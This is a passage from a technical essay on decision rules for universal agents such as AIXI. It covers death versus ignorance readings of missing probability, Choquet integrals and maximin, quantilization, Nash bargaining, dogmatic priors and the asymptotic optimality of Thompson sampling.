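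AIXI also becomes overconfident about its survival. Suppose its environment has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at every step, and it initially gives this hypothesis the same weight as an otherwise identical one without the danger. Each step it survives slightly favours the safe hypothesis, and after 22 steps AIXI considers safety about ten times as likely as danger. Only its own death could be evidence for the dangerous hypothesis, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that when the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero, however dangerous the environment is.

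The estimate falls only for the course of action that AIXI follows, and so only for dangers that it has repeatedly survived. If AIXI never takes an action that would send it off a cliff, its experience is equally likely whether or not the fall is deadly, so it can go on believing that the fall would kill it.

Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program may stop predicting because of a flaw in its code, even in a world where the agent would survive. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth says more directly that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation.

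### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. On this view, when a program stops predicting, the agent has no guidance from that program about what comes next, but it does not expect the world to end. The universal mixture is then a practical way of combining predictions, and using it does not require believing that any particular program is true.

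In the example above, the good percept has a probability of at least 0.5 and the poor one at least 0.3. The remaining 0.2 could be split between them in any way, so the good percept's probability may be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The possible distributions form a credal set, which Wyeth and Hutter call the core of the semimeasure. It contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least the probability the semimeasure gives it.

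To value a policy directly from the semimeasure, they use an integral introduced by the mathematician Gustave Choquet in 1954. For a utility function $f$ that is never negative, the Choquet integral is

$$\oint f\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\,db$$

For each level $b$, the Choquet integral takes the probability $\nu(f \ge b)$ that utility is at least $b$, and it adds up these probabilities over all levels. If there are only a few possible utilities, the calculation has the same form as Buchak's, but the weights come from the semimeasure rather than from an attitude to risk. If no probability is missing, the Choquet integral equals the expected utility.

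Suppose the good percept has a utility of 1 and the poor one 0.4. The agent is certain to get at least 0.4, so the integral counts that amount in full, even though the probabilities of the two percepts add up to only 0.8. The good percept adds another 0.6 with probability 0.5, so the integral is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The lowest expected utility in the credal set is also 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. For a bounded utility function and a semimeasure like AIXI's, a theorem by Gilboa and Schmeidler implies that the Choquet integral always equals the minimum expected utility over the core. An agent that maximises the integral therefore follows the maximin rule.

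A third possibility is Solomonoff normalisation, named after Ray Solomonoff, who devised the universal prior. It ignores hypotheses that have stopped predicting and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. The three treatments give different values:

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.62 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.70 |
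| Normalisation | 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.4 | 0.775 |

Someone could accept every probability that AIXI's programs assign and still defend any of these values. Wyeth and Hutter think there is no standard way to redistribute the missing probability, and none that keeps the mixture computable from below.

### When the two interpretations agree

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral gives AIXI's usual recursive value, provided that there are finitely many possible rewards and the smallest is 0. When predictions stop, the agent assumes the worst possible future, in which the reward is 0 at every step, the same as if it had died.

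The death and worst-case interpretations no longer agree when rewards are negative. Suppose every reward is either -1 or 0. A history that ends in death keeps the total it has reached, which is the best possible outcome from then on. In the worst continuation, every later reward is -1. The death interpretation therefore makes missing probability attractive, while the worst-case interpretation makes it as bad as possible.

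A designer who accepts the death interpretation can assign a utility to every finite history as well as every infinite one. An agent might consider a short, heroic life better than any longer life that begins the same way. The Choquet integral does not allow this, because it always gives a history that breaks off the same value as its worst continuation. So Choquet integrals cannot represent every utility that the death interpretation allows. A best policy still exists if the utility is continuous.

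The restriction makes the values easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter consider a utility function over infinite histories that is continuous and never negative. They prove that if programs can approximate both this function and the environment's probabilities from below, a program can also approximate the Choquet value of the best policy from below. This can fail under the death interpretation. For instance, if all the rewards are 0 or negative, a program can approximate the values from above but typically not from below.

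This advantage is modest, because a program that approximates the value gives no bound on its remaining error. The best existing method for approximating AIXI needs only a weaker property, which the usual value function already has, so the new result does not directly improve that method. Bayesian updating can also destroy the stronger property, because it divides one probability by another. The agent can avoid the division by continuing to use its original, unscaled probabilities for the histories that are still possible. A policy that was best at the start remains best under this calculation, except after histories that had a probability of zero.

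### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter's example of a "perilous" environment shows how much the choice of interpretation can matter. The agent can take action 1, which always gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount factor is 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on.

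An agent that always takes action 1 collects 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has a probability of $2^{-t}$ of still being there to collect the reward at step $t$. Under the death interpretation, its value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \cdot 2 \cdot 2^{-t} = 2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \cdots\right) = \tfrac23$$

So action 1 is better.

Now suppose that the missing probability stands for ignorance and that 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. When predictions stop, the worst that can happen is a reward of 1 at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter observe that action 2 is then worth more than under the death interpretation, without giving a figure. A short calculation supplies it. The agent gets 2 at step $t$ with a probability of $2^{-t}$, and otherwise it assumes that it gets 1, so the value is

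$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\left(2 \cdot 2^{-t} + 1 \cdot (1 - 2^{-t})\right) = 1 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac43$$

Action 1 involves no missing probability and is still worth 1, so the ranking is reversed. The worst-case agent risks nothing by taking action 2, because the worst outcome it considers is a reward of 1 at every step, which is what action 1 gives.

The result depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If the list also includes 0, the Choquet value of action 2 falls back to 2/3, although the environment never gives a reward of 0. If the lowest listed reward is $m$, always taking action 2 has value $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23 m$, which is more than 1 if $m$ is above 0.5. An agent may therefore change its behaviour because of a reward it will never receive. A critic of maximin will see this as a serious flaw, but a defender can reply that an agent that knows nothing about what happens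 next must get the full range of possibilities from somewhere.

The death interpretation has a similar weakness. If we subtract 1 from both rewards in the perilous environment, action 1 gives a reward of 0 and action 2 gives a reward of 1. Under the death interpretation, always taking action 1 is then worth 0 and always taking action 2 is worth 1/3, so the agent switches to action 2. The Choquet values are also 0 and 1/3, but both are exactly 1 lower than before, so an agent that uses them makes the same choice as it did originally. Adding a constant to every possible reward changes all Choquet values by the same amount. A change of scale therefore cannot make an agent that uses the Choquet integral suicidal, provided that the designer also changes the list of possible rewards.

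### Is AIXI a maximin agent?

If its rewards are never negative and include 0, the standard AIXI can be described equally well as maximising expected utility with death valued at 0, or as maximising the worst expected utility over a credal set. Nobody could tell which description is correct by observing its choices.

AIXI is still not cautious in the sense that critics of expected utility have in mind. It assumes the worst only about probability that its hypotheses leave unassigned, and it still averages over environments with weights $2^{-K}$. In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, both environments assigned all their probability, so AIXI would take the risk on either description. AIXI's credal set arises only because some programs never finish, whereas Kosoy and Appel's agent can have a wide credal set because its designer thinks that some part of the world is too complicated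 to predict.

Experience also narrows the difference between the two interpretations. The theorem on AIXI's growing confidence in its survival does not depend on what the missing probability means. If the true environment is computable, the probability missing from AIXI's prediction of the next percept tends to zero along the path it follows. The choice of interpretation therefore matters most for an inexperienced AIXI, and for actions that an experienced one has never tried.

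Wyeth and Hutter say that their interpretation alone does not justify pessimism. Someone could accept that the missing 0.2 stands for ignorance and then assume the best, which gives a value of 0.82 in the earlier example. They could also take a weighted average of the best and worst cases, as Hurwicz suggested. Wyeth and Hutter also mention looking for a form of normalisation with a good philosophical justification. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the paper as one line of evidence that pessimism may be natural for an ignorant agent, and says its implications for rationality need further study.

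The evidence seems weak so far. The Choquet integral reproduces AIXI's usual value, but Wyeth and Hutter call this almost a coincidence, and the match depends on a reward scale whose minimum happens to equal the implicit reward for death. Being able to approximate a value from below is useful to a theorist, but it is no reason to expect the worst. The paper is also exploratory and only sketches some of its proofs.

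Wyeth and Hutter's results are also compatible with expected utility. They prove that for utilities that are never negative, the Choquet integral equals an ordinary expected utility in which a history that breaks off has the utility of its worst continuation. A theorist who dislikes the maximin rule can therefore describe the same agent without it.

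## Whether the alternatives are expected utility in another form

If every rival rule is expected utility in another form, as Wyeth and Hutter's worst-case rule partly is, the dispute over AIXI's decision rule may be mostly about wording. Vanessa Kosoy thinks her three useful departures from expected utility can all be restated in its terms. But any behaviour, however pointless, can be restated that way by a trivial method, so a defender of expected utility has to explain why only some restatements show that a rule is really expected utility.

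### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of a robot that only twitches. Nobody would call it goal-directed, but it maximises expected utility if a twitch has utility 1 and anything else has utility 0. No series of trades can exploit it, because its utility doesn't depend on anything a trader could take away.

The same construction works for any policy $\pi$. Suppose the reward at each step is 1 if the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 otherwise, with the usual discounting. An agent that follows $\pi$ then collects the highest possible total in any environment, so $\pi$ is Bayes-optimal for any prior, as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes. If $\pi$ sometimes chooses at random, the reward can be 1 for each action it might choose. One can also change the beliefs instead of the utilities, since an agent certain that any departure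 from $\pi$ leads to disaster will follow $\pi$.

By this standard, an agent that makes Allais's choices also maximises expected utility. This is consistent with the earlier proof that no utility function fits those choices, because the proof assumed that the outcomes were amounts of money. The construction assigns utilities to whole histories instead, so winning nothing after choosing B can have a different utility from winning nothing after choosing D.

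Richard Ngo describes the problem as a dilemma about what an outcome is. Omohundro's traveller keeps paying for taxis around the same three cities. The traveller is wasting money if the outcomes are cities, but utilities for single states of the world are a clumsy way to describe goals that unfold over time. If the outcomes are whole journeys, the traveller may simply enjoy taxi rides, and no behaviour can count as incoherent. The general versions of AIXI assign utilities to whole histories, so they face the second problem.

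The charge does not apply to AIXI's own definition, because the designer fixes the reward before the agent acts. But as Bales pointed out, it is a serious problem for predictions about advanced AI that rest on the axioms alone. It also undercuts the quick reply to critics that Buchak's agent maximises *some* expected utility, since this is true only in a sense that also covers the twitching robot.

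### Simple goals and contrived ones

The twitching robot's utility function seems contrived because it merely repeats the policy. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that we cannot exclude such functions by looking for the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann study how a machine might infer people's goals from what they do. An explanation of someone's behaviour needs two parts, a reward function and a planner, which is the method the person uses to turn the reward into actions. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player who wants to win or an excellent player who wants to lose. They show that any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the planner to suit it. A machine that picks the wrong reward function can serve the person's real goals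 almost as badly as possible.

A preference for short explanations does not remove the wrong ones. Three of them are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself:

- The person has no goals and just follows the policy.
- The person perfectly maximises a reward for following the policy.
- The person perfectly minimises a reward for departing from it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable explanation of human behaviour, with ordinary goals and biases, is longer than the three bad explanations because it also contains information about which actions were mistakes. They assume, but do not prove, that this extra information is substantial. If the shortest program for human behaviour consists of a goal and a flawed planner, the three bad explanations have to build on that program and so are slightly longer. Even then, the margin is too small for a machine to rely on with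 much confidence.

Kosoy disagrees with their conclusion, and her proposed measure of how agent-like a policy is shows why. For each candidate goal and prior, the measure takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well by that goal as the policy does, and subtracts the length of the description of the goal and the prior. The policy's score is the largest difference that any candidate gives, so scoring a policy doesn't involve finding its shortest explanation.

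Suppose the shortest program for some policy has 1,000 bits. The contrived goal of following that policy also takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and matching the policy's performance at that goal takes a program of about 1,000 bits, so the difference between the two lengths is roughly 0. Now suppose another goal takes 200 bits to describe, including the prior, and no program shorter than 900 bits achieves it as well as the policy does. The difference is then 700 bits. Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

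A policy's score is at most the length of its shortest program plus a constant, so the twitching robot scores close to 0. AIXI's score is infinite. A policy of random choices has a very long description, but Kosoy conjectures that such policies nearly always score low. Changing the reference machine changes a score by at most a constant, which is an advantage over Legg and Hutter's measure.

With a measure like this, "the agent maximises expected utility" becomes a substantive claim that a goal much simpler than the agent explains much of what the agent does. But the axioms do not imply that an ideal agent has such a simple goal, because they put no limit on how complicated a utility function may be. An agent that will not lie, even to prevent a hundred later lies, follows a short rule, and the utility function that explains its behaviour has to include that rule. Such an agent may score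 low on the measure without having made any mistake.

The measure is also unfinished. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy worried that some very agentic programs might get low scores, because a program that explicitly searches for the best plan can be short, and a short program cannot have a high score. She had also conjectured that AIXI's policy determines its utility function, except for differences too small to matter. The conjecture was false as stated, though other versions may be true. So we can reject the most contrived utility functions, but nobody has a reliable method for picking out the right one.

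### The game against Murphy

Kosoy's first useful departure from expected utility is infra-Bayesianism, in which the agent maximises its lowest expected utility over a credal set. She restates this as a zero-sum game between the agent, who picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary called Murphy, who picks a distribution from the credal set. Each player maximises expected utility in the ordinary way.

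The restatement relies on the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. If the agent may randomise over policies, and the credal set $C$ is closed and convex, then under some further technical conditions

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu\in C}\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[u] \;=\; \min_{\mu\in C}\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[u]$$

On the left, the agent commits first and Murphy responds, while on the right Murphy goes first. Let $V$ be the common value and $\mu^*$ be Murphy's best choice on the right, which statisticians call the least favourable distribution. A maximin policy gets at least $V$ under every distribution in the set, including $\mu^*$, and no policy gets more than $V$ under $\mu^*$. The maximin policy therefore gets exactly $V$ under $\mu^*$, so a Bayesian with prior $\mu^*$ could have chosen it.

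In the earlier example, the agent knew only that the probability of environment A lay between 0.5 and 0.9. It preferred a sure 0.6 to a gamble that paid 1 in A and nothing in B. A Bayesian who assigned A its least favourable probability, 0.5, would also take the sure payoff.

Suppose the same agent must now choose between a sure 0.3 and a gamble that pays 1 in B and nothing in A. At worst the probability of A is 0.9 and the gamble is worth 0.1, so the agent again takes the sure payoff. A Bayesian who thought A had a probability of 0.9 would do the same. But no Bayesian would refuse both gambles, because refusing the first requires assigning A a probability of at most 0.6, and refusing the second requires at least 0.7. The least favourable distribution changes with the options, so no single prior explains both choices.

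A defender of expected utility has a good answer to this if the agent plans its whole life at once. Suppose the agent knows that it will face both choices and that the payoffs add up. Taking both gambles gives it exactly 1 in either environment, while the two sure payoffs total only 0.9. The maximin agent therefore takes both gambles, and so does a Bayesian who gives A a probability of 0.65. We can describe AIXI as choosing one policy before its first percept, and an agent that does this faces only one decision problem and needs only one least favourable prior.

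That prior still depends on what the agent wants. If the agent had a different reward function, Murphy would pick a different distribution, even though the evidence about the world is the same. AIXI's prior is based on the lengths of programs and does not depend on its rewards. If we call the least favourable distribution the agent's beliefs, we give up the separation between belief and desire that Savage's theorem was supposed to provide.

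The least favourable prior also may not explain why the agent acts as it does. With the coin whose bias could be anything, the maximin agent prefers a fair lottery between the two bets to either bet. The least favourable prior gives heads a probability of 0.5, which makes every way of betting worth 0.5, so a Bayesian with that prior has no reason to prefer the lottery.

Still, the game is more than a relabelling, because it lets theorists use results about games. In Kosoy's example, two infra-Bayesian agents play a zero-sum game, and each treats the other as Murphy. If both can randomise and each has the game among its hypotheses, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. A similar result is much harder to prove for ordinary Bayesian agents, because each usually needs an exact model of the other.

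### Quantilization

Kosoy regards the other two departures, quantilization and Nash bargaining, as special cases of infra-Bayesianism. She left the details to a forthcoming article by Appel, but the basic reductions need only elementary mathematics.

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization for agents whose utility function may leave out something important. A maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which may be one that does terrible damage the designer forgot to penalise. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions that are probably fairly safe, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their combined probability under $\gamma$ reaches a fraction $q$, and picks one of these at random in proportion to $\gamma$. If there are 1,000 equally likely actions and $q$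 is 0.1, it draws one from the best 100.

The quantilizer never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. If $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution, then for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

If one in 10,000 of a person's plans would end in disaster, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 causes disaster at most one time in 1,000. Its designer doesn't need to know which plans are dangerous.

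To see how this rule comes from a worst case, suppose the agent knows the utility $u(a)$ of each action but not its hidden cost. It knows only that the average cost under $\gamma$ is at most some number $k$. It chooses a distribution $p$ over actions, and then Murphy chooses the costs. Murphy does the most damage by putting the whole cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised most in comparison with $\gamma$. The agent is therefore guaranteed

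$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)\;-\;k\,\max_a\frac{p(a)}{\gamma(a)}$$

If the agent decides to make no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, it does best to raise the probabilities of the most useful actions to that limit and never take the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

The same calculation gives the $q$ to use. Suppose that under $\gamma$ the utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $k$ is 0.005.

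| Fraction $q$ | Expected utility before costs | Highest expected cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.1 | 0.875 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

The best choice is 0.1. For utilities spread like this, the general formula is $\sqrt{2k}$, as long as $k$ is at most 0.5. The agent comes closer to ordinary maximising as the potential hidden costs get smaller.

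By the minimax theorem, there are also costs against which a Bayesian would be willing to quantilize. In the example, every action with a utility above 0.9 has a hidden cost equal to the excess, and the other actions have no cost. This uses up Murphy's allowance exactly, because a tenth of the actions have an average cost of 0.05. Every action in the top tenth is then worth 0.9, so a Bayesian who was sure of these costs would be willing to choose among those actions at random. But it would be just as willing to take the top-ranked action every time, which is what Taylor wanted to avoid. It would also have to believe that the hidden costs exactly cancel the advantages that matter to its present goal, and to change that belief whenever somebody gave it a new goal.

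Kosoy's restatement of quantilization is therefore mathematically sound, and it usefully connects $q$ to an assumption about hidden costs. But it is no more plausible as an account of what the agent believes than the least favourable prior in the game against Murphy.

### Nash bargaining

John Nash proposed his solution to the bargaining problem in 1950. Two people have to agree on an option, which may be a lottery. Let $x$ and $y$ be their expected utilities, measured from what each would get if they failed to agree. Under Nash's solution, they should choose the option with the largest product $xy$. The rule doesn't require a common unit of utility, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, and the same option still has the largest product. Garrabrant's geometric average leads to the same choices when the two people have equal weight.

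Maximising the product is the same as maximising its square root, and we can write the square root as a minimum of weighted sums. The average of two numbers that are not negative is at least as large as their geometric mean, so for any positive $t$

$$\frac12\left(tx+\frac{y}{t}\right)\;\ge\;\sqrt{tx\cdot\frac{y}{t}}=\sqrt{xy}$$

The two sides are equal when $tx = y/t$, which means that $t=\sqrt{y/x}$. For positive $x$ and $y$, it follows that

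$$\sqrt{xy}=\min_{t>0}\;\frac12\left(tx+\frac{y}{t}\right)$$

For any fixed $t$, the expression on the right is a weighted sum of two utilities, and Harsanyi's theorem allows an expected utility maximiser to have such a sum as its utility function. In Nash's rule, Murphy instead chooses the weights after seeing the option. The same construction works for more than two people if Murphy can choose any positive weights with a fixed product.

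In Garrabrant's example of a couple, if Bob does not get the job in California, Atlanta is better than Boston for Alice by 0.2 and worse for Bob by 0.3. If the weights are fixed at $t$ for Alice and $1/t$ for Bob, the couple should prefer Atlanta when $0.2t$ is more than $0.3/t$, that is, when $t$ is above about 1.22. The chance that Bob gets the job does not affect this preference, as independence requires.

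Under Nash's rule, however, if we take failure to agree as worth 0 to both, $t$ depends on what the whole plan gives each of them. Without a chance of California, they choose Boston, which gives Alice 0.4 and Bob 0.5, so $t$ is $\sqrt{0.5/0.4}$, or about 1.12. With an 80 per cent chance of California and Atlanta as the fallback, Alice has 0.44 and Bob 0.84, so $t$ is about 1.38. Boston is better at the first value of $t$ and Atlanta at the second, so the couple's preference between the two cities reverses because the chance of California has changed how much each person's interests count.

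These weights are not probabilities, since $t/2$ and $1/(2t)$ sum to more than 1 unless $t$ is 1. An ordinary credal set cannot contain them, but infra-Bayesianism's scale factors can represent them. The uncertainty is also odd, because Alice and Bob know all the relevant facts and Murphy chooses only how to compare their interests.

### A formula that fits almost every rule

We can get a more general result by changing what "expected utility" means. The usual formula multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility and adds up the results. The computer scientists Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern keep the form of this calculation but let almost everything in it vary. Likelihoods can be words such as "unlikely" or sets of probabilities, utilities can also be words, and other operations can replace multiplication and addition. The replacement for addition must not depend on the order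 or grouping of the terms, and a certain outcome must keep its own utility.

Chu and Halpern prove in *Great Expectations. Part I* that every preference relation between acts has a generalised expected utility representation, even if the relation is circular or incomplete. In the proof, each outcome is its own utility and each event is its own likelihood. "Multiplying" an event by an outcome pairs them, and "adding" the pairs lists them. Suppose that taking an umbrella will keep me dry if it rains and be a nuisance if it does not. The generalised expected utility of taking it is then the list (rain, dry), (no rain, nuisance), which is just a description of the act. Chu and Halpern then rank these lists in whatever order I rank the acts.

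This is much like the reward for following one's own policy. Chu and Halpern accept that the framework gives no guidance on how to decide, and regard this as an advantage in a framework for comparing rules. The framework's content comes from the restrictions one adds. They show that each of Savage's postulates corresponds to a restriction on the operations and on how the resulting values compare. Some natural restrictions rule out no preferences. For example, the formula can still represent every preference relation even if adding the same thing to two values must never reverse their order.

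In *Great Expectations. Part II*, Chu and Halpern ask the harder question of when the formula can represent a decision rule itself. A rule such as maximin takes an agent's tastes, and sometimes its beliefs, and produces preferences. To represent the rule, the formula has to give the right preferences for every set of tastes and beliefs without altering those tastes or beliefs. Chu and Halpern prove that this is possible exactly when the rule ranks sure utilities in their own order and treats two acts alike if they give the same utilities with the same likelihoods.

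Maximin meets both conditions. It assigns an event a likelihood of 1 if it can happen and 0 if it cannot, and it takes the minimum instead of adding. Under maximin expected utility, the value of an action is a list of ordinary expected utilities, one for each distribution in the credal set. If the probability of A is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, the risky action has the value (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) and the safe one (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The agent calculates these lists by ordinary multiplication and addition, and departs from expected utility only when it compares two lists by their smallest entries.

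Choosing by the Choquet integral fails the second condition. In Chu and Halpern's example there are three states, and the agent is certain that the true state is one of the first two but has no idea which. One act pays 1, 2 and 3 in the three states, and another pays 3, 2 and 1. The agent's degree of belief in each single state is 0, so its degree of belief in each payoff is also 0 for either act. But the first act might pay only 1, and the second is sure to pay at least 2, so their Choquet integrals are 1 and 2. The formula can represent this rule only if we may replace the agent's beliefs and tastes with others that have the same order, and it can then represent any rule that ranks sure outcomes by their utility.

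Weng's *Axiomatic Foundations for a Class of Generalized Expected Utility* (2012) gives a less permissive generalisation, in which the replacement for multiplication must distribute over the replacement for addition, as in ordinary arithmetic. Weng proves a theorem very like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, with an independence axiom but without probabilities or complete preferences. The agents it describes, some of which reason with degrees of possibility, still keep to their plans, as an expected utility maximiser does. This generalisation lies between expected utility and a formula that fits everything, but it excludes Kosoy's first departure, because the maximin agent with the coin of unknown bias would break Weng's independence axiom too.

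### Defence or concession

Kosoy concludes from the restatements only that the theory built around von Neumann and Morgenstern's model remains useful even for the departures, and the examples support this. In each example, the agent still has numerical utilities and averages over chances that it knows, and its designer can use the minimax theorem to find its best policy.

None of this helps someone who thinks rationality requires the axioms, because the restatement does not change the choices. Murphy and the agent each satisfy independence as players in their game, but the agent's preferences between its real options violate it, because Murphy's choice depends on what those options are. The restated agent still prefers a lottery between two bets to either bet, and Alice and Bob still change their minds about Atlanta.

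A defender might say that these agents count as expected utility maximisers because their restatements are not contrived. This is partly right, because a short program can work out the least favourable prior from the credal set and the utility function, which means the prior is not just a copy of the agent's behaviour. But the program has to solve the maximin problem to find that prior, so we could describe the agent as a Bayesian only after using the rival rule to work out its prior.

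The restatements therefore support expected utility as a set of tools, but leave open the possibility that an ideal agent would use another rule. Kosoy can accept this, because she never claimed that the axioms were beyond question. She does demand a demonstrably superior alternative, and if a maximin agent or a quantilizer does better on some concrete problem, a defender of expected utility cannot dismiss that result by pointing out that the winner was playing a game against Murphy.

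## Whether universal agents perform well without maximising expected utility

AIXI scores highest on the Legg-Hutter measure by definition, so we need another test to tell whether an agent with a different rule performs as well as one that maximises expected utility. The usual test compares the agent, in each environment separately, with one that knew the environment from the start. We assume for now that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

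### Asymptotic optimality

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment on its list, it eventually does about as well as the best policy for that environment. If the agent follows policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$, this means that

$$V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected discounted reward from then on, and $V_\mu^*$ is the maximum of this expected reward over all policies.

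A Bayes-optimal agent, such as AIXI, has the highest average value at the start under its own prior, but it can perform badly forever in an environment to which that prior gave little weight. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually performs well in every environment in the class it considers, although it may perform badly for the first million steps.

The two standards come apart even in the choice between the safe action and the risky one. Suppose the agent now makes this choice at every step, and its discount factor falls by 10 per cent a step. The safe action always gives 0.6, and the risky one always gives 1 in environment A and 0 in B, so a single try reveals which environment the agent is in. Let $p$ be the weight of A. If the agent tries the risky action first, it collects 1 forever in A. In B it loses one reward and then collects 0.6 forever, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Trying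 is better than always playing safe if

$$p + 0.54\,(1-p) > 0.6$$

so $p$ has to be above about 0.13. An agent that chooses as AIXI does and gives A a weight of 0.1 will play safe. It learns nothing by doing so, so it plays safe at the next step too, and at every step after that. If it is in fact in A, it collects 0.6 a step when it could have had 1. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI itself is not asymptotically optimal over all computable environments.

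Asymptotic optimality has several versions. The strong version requires the gap to go to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that can pull a good lever or a bad one, and pulls the bad one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It has made only ten mistakes by step 1,000, and the average gap goes to zero as the mistakes become rarer. But the gap is just as large at each new mistake, so the agent is not optimal in the strong sense. A third version, optimality in mean, requires the *expected* gap at step $t$ to go to zero.

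### The dogmatic prior

Replacing the weight of 0.1 with a simplicity prior would not necessarily make AIXI perform well, although such a prior works well for pure prediction. If a program generates a sequence of bits, a predictor using the universal prior makes a limited number of errors, and changing the reference machine changes that limit only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such protection, because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it took. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but may never learn the value of the alternatives.

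The proof constructs what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior from a small number $\varepsilon$ and any computable policy $\pi$, even a bad one.

1. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 forever.
2. Form a new mixture, $\xi' = \tfrac12\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. Every environment still has some weight, so $\xi'$ is a universal mixture too, for a different reference machine.
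3. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture give every percept the same probability, so experience never changes their relative weights. After normalisation, $\nu$ keeps a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$.
4. Departing from $\pi$ is worth nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ in all. As long as following $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$, AIXI follows $\pi$.

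With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that any departure from $\pi$ will ruin it, and it never departs as long as the value of $\pi$ stays above 0.01. If the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, AIXI will also get only a third right, although it could get half right by tossing a coin. If the task is to choose between levers, it can stay forever on any lever that sometimes gives a reward.

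Nobody would choose this prior on purpose, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, because it satisfies every condition for a universal prior. Requiring the new reference machine to run the old machine's programs with little extra code would not rule it out, since seven extra bits are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The code for running the new machine's programs on the old one has to include a description of $\pi$, so it is also short if $\pi$ is simple. In any case, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that judging one machine by another only moves the problem to the second machine.

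Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The same paper shows that every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival ever acts differently from a policy $\pi$, some computable environment gives reward 1 forever after $\pi$'s action and 0 forever after the rival's, so the rival does worse than $\pi$ in that environment.

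Maximising expected utility does not by itself guarantee good performance, even if the agent has unlimited computing power and its hypotheses include the true one. But the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the agent can always get from any state of its environment to any other and looks further and further ahead as it ages. An agent that cares only about the next reward also does well at predicting bits, because possible future losses don't affect its choices.

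### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed a way of choosing between two treatments whose success rates are unknown. Leike and colleagues apply it to universal agents. Like AIXI, the agent has a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. But when it acts, it draws one environment at random, with probability equal to that environment's current weight, instead of averaging over all of them. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps that contain nearly all of the remaining discounted reward. If each step's reward counts 10 per cent less than the one before, the next 29 steps carry 95 per cent of the total weight. The agent needs to follow each policy this long because some rewards come only after a long series of the right actions.

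Thompson sampling is provably asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment on a countable list. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it or others like it. If the best policy for some false environment would earn more reward there than any policy can earn in the true one, the agent will eventually draw that environment, follow that policy and earn less than expected, and the false environment will lose weight. An environment keeps its weight only if the agent cannot tell it from the true one while following its best policy, so that policy is nearly optimal in the true environment as well.

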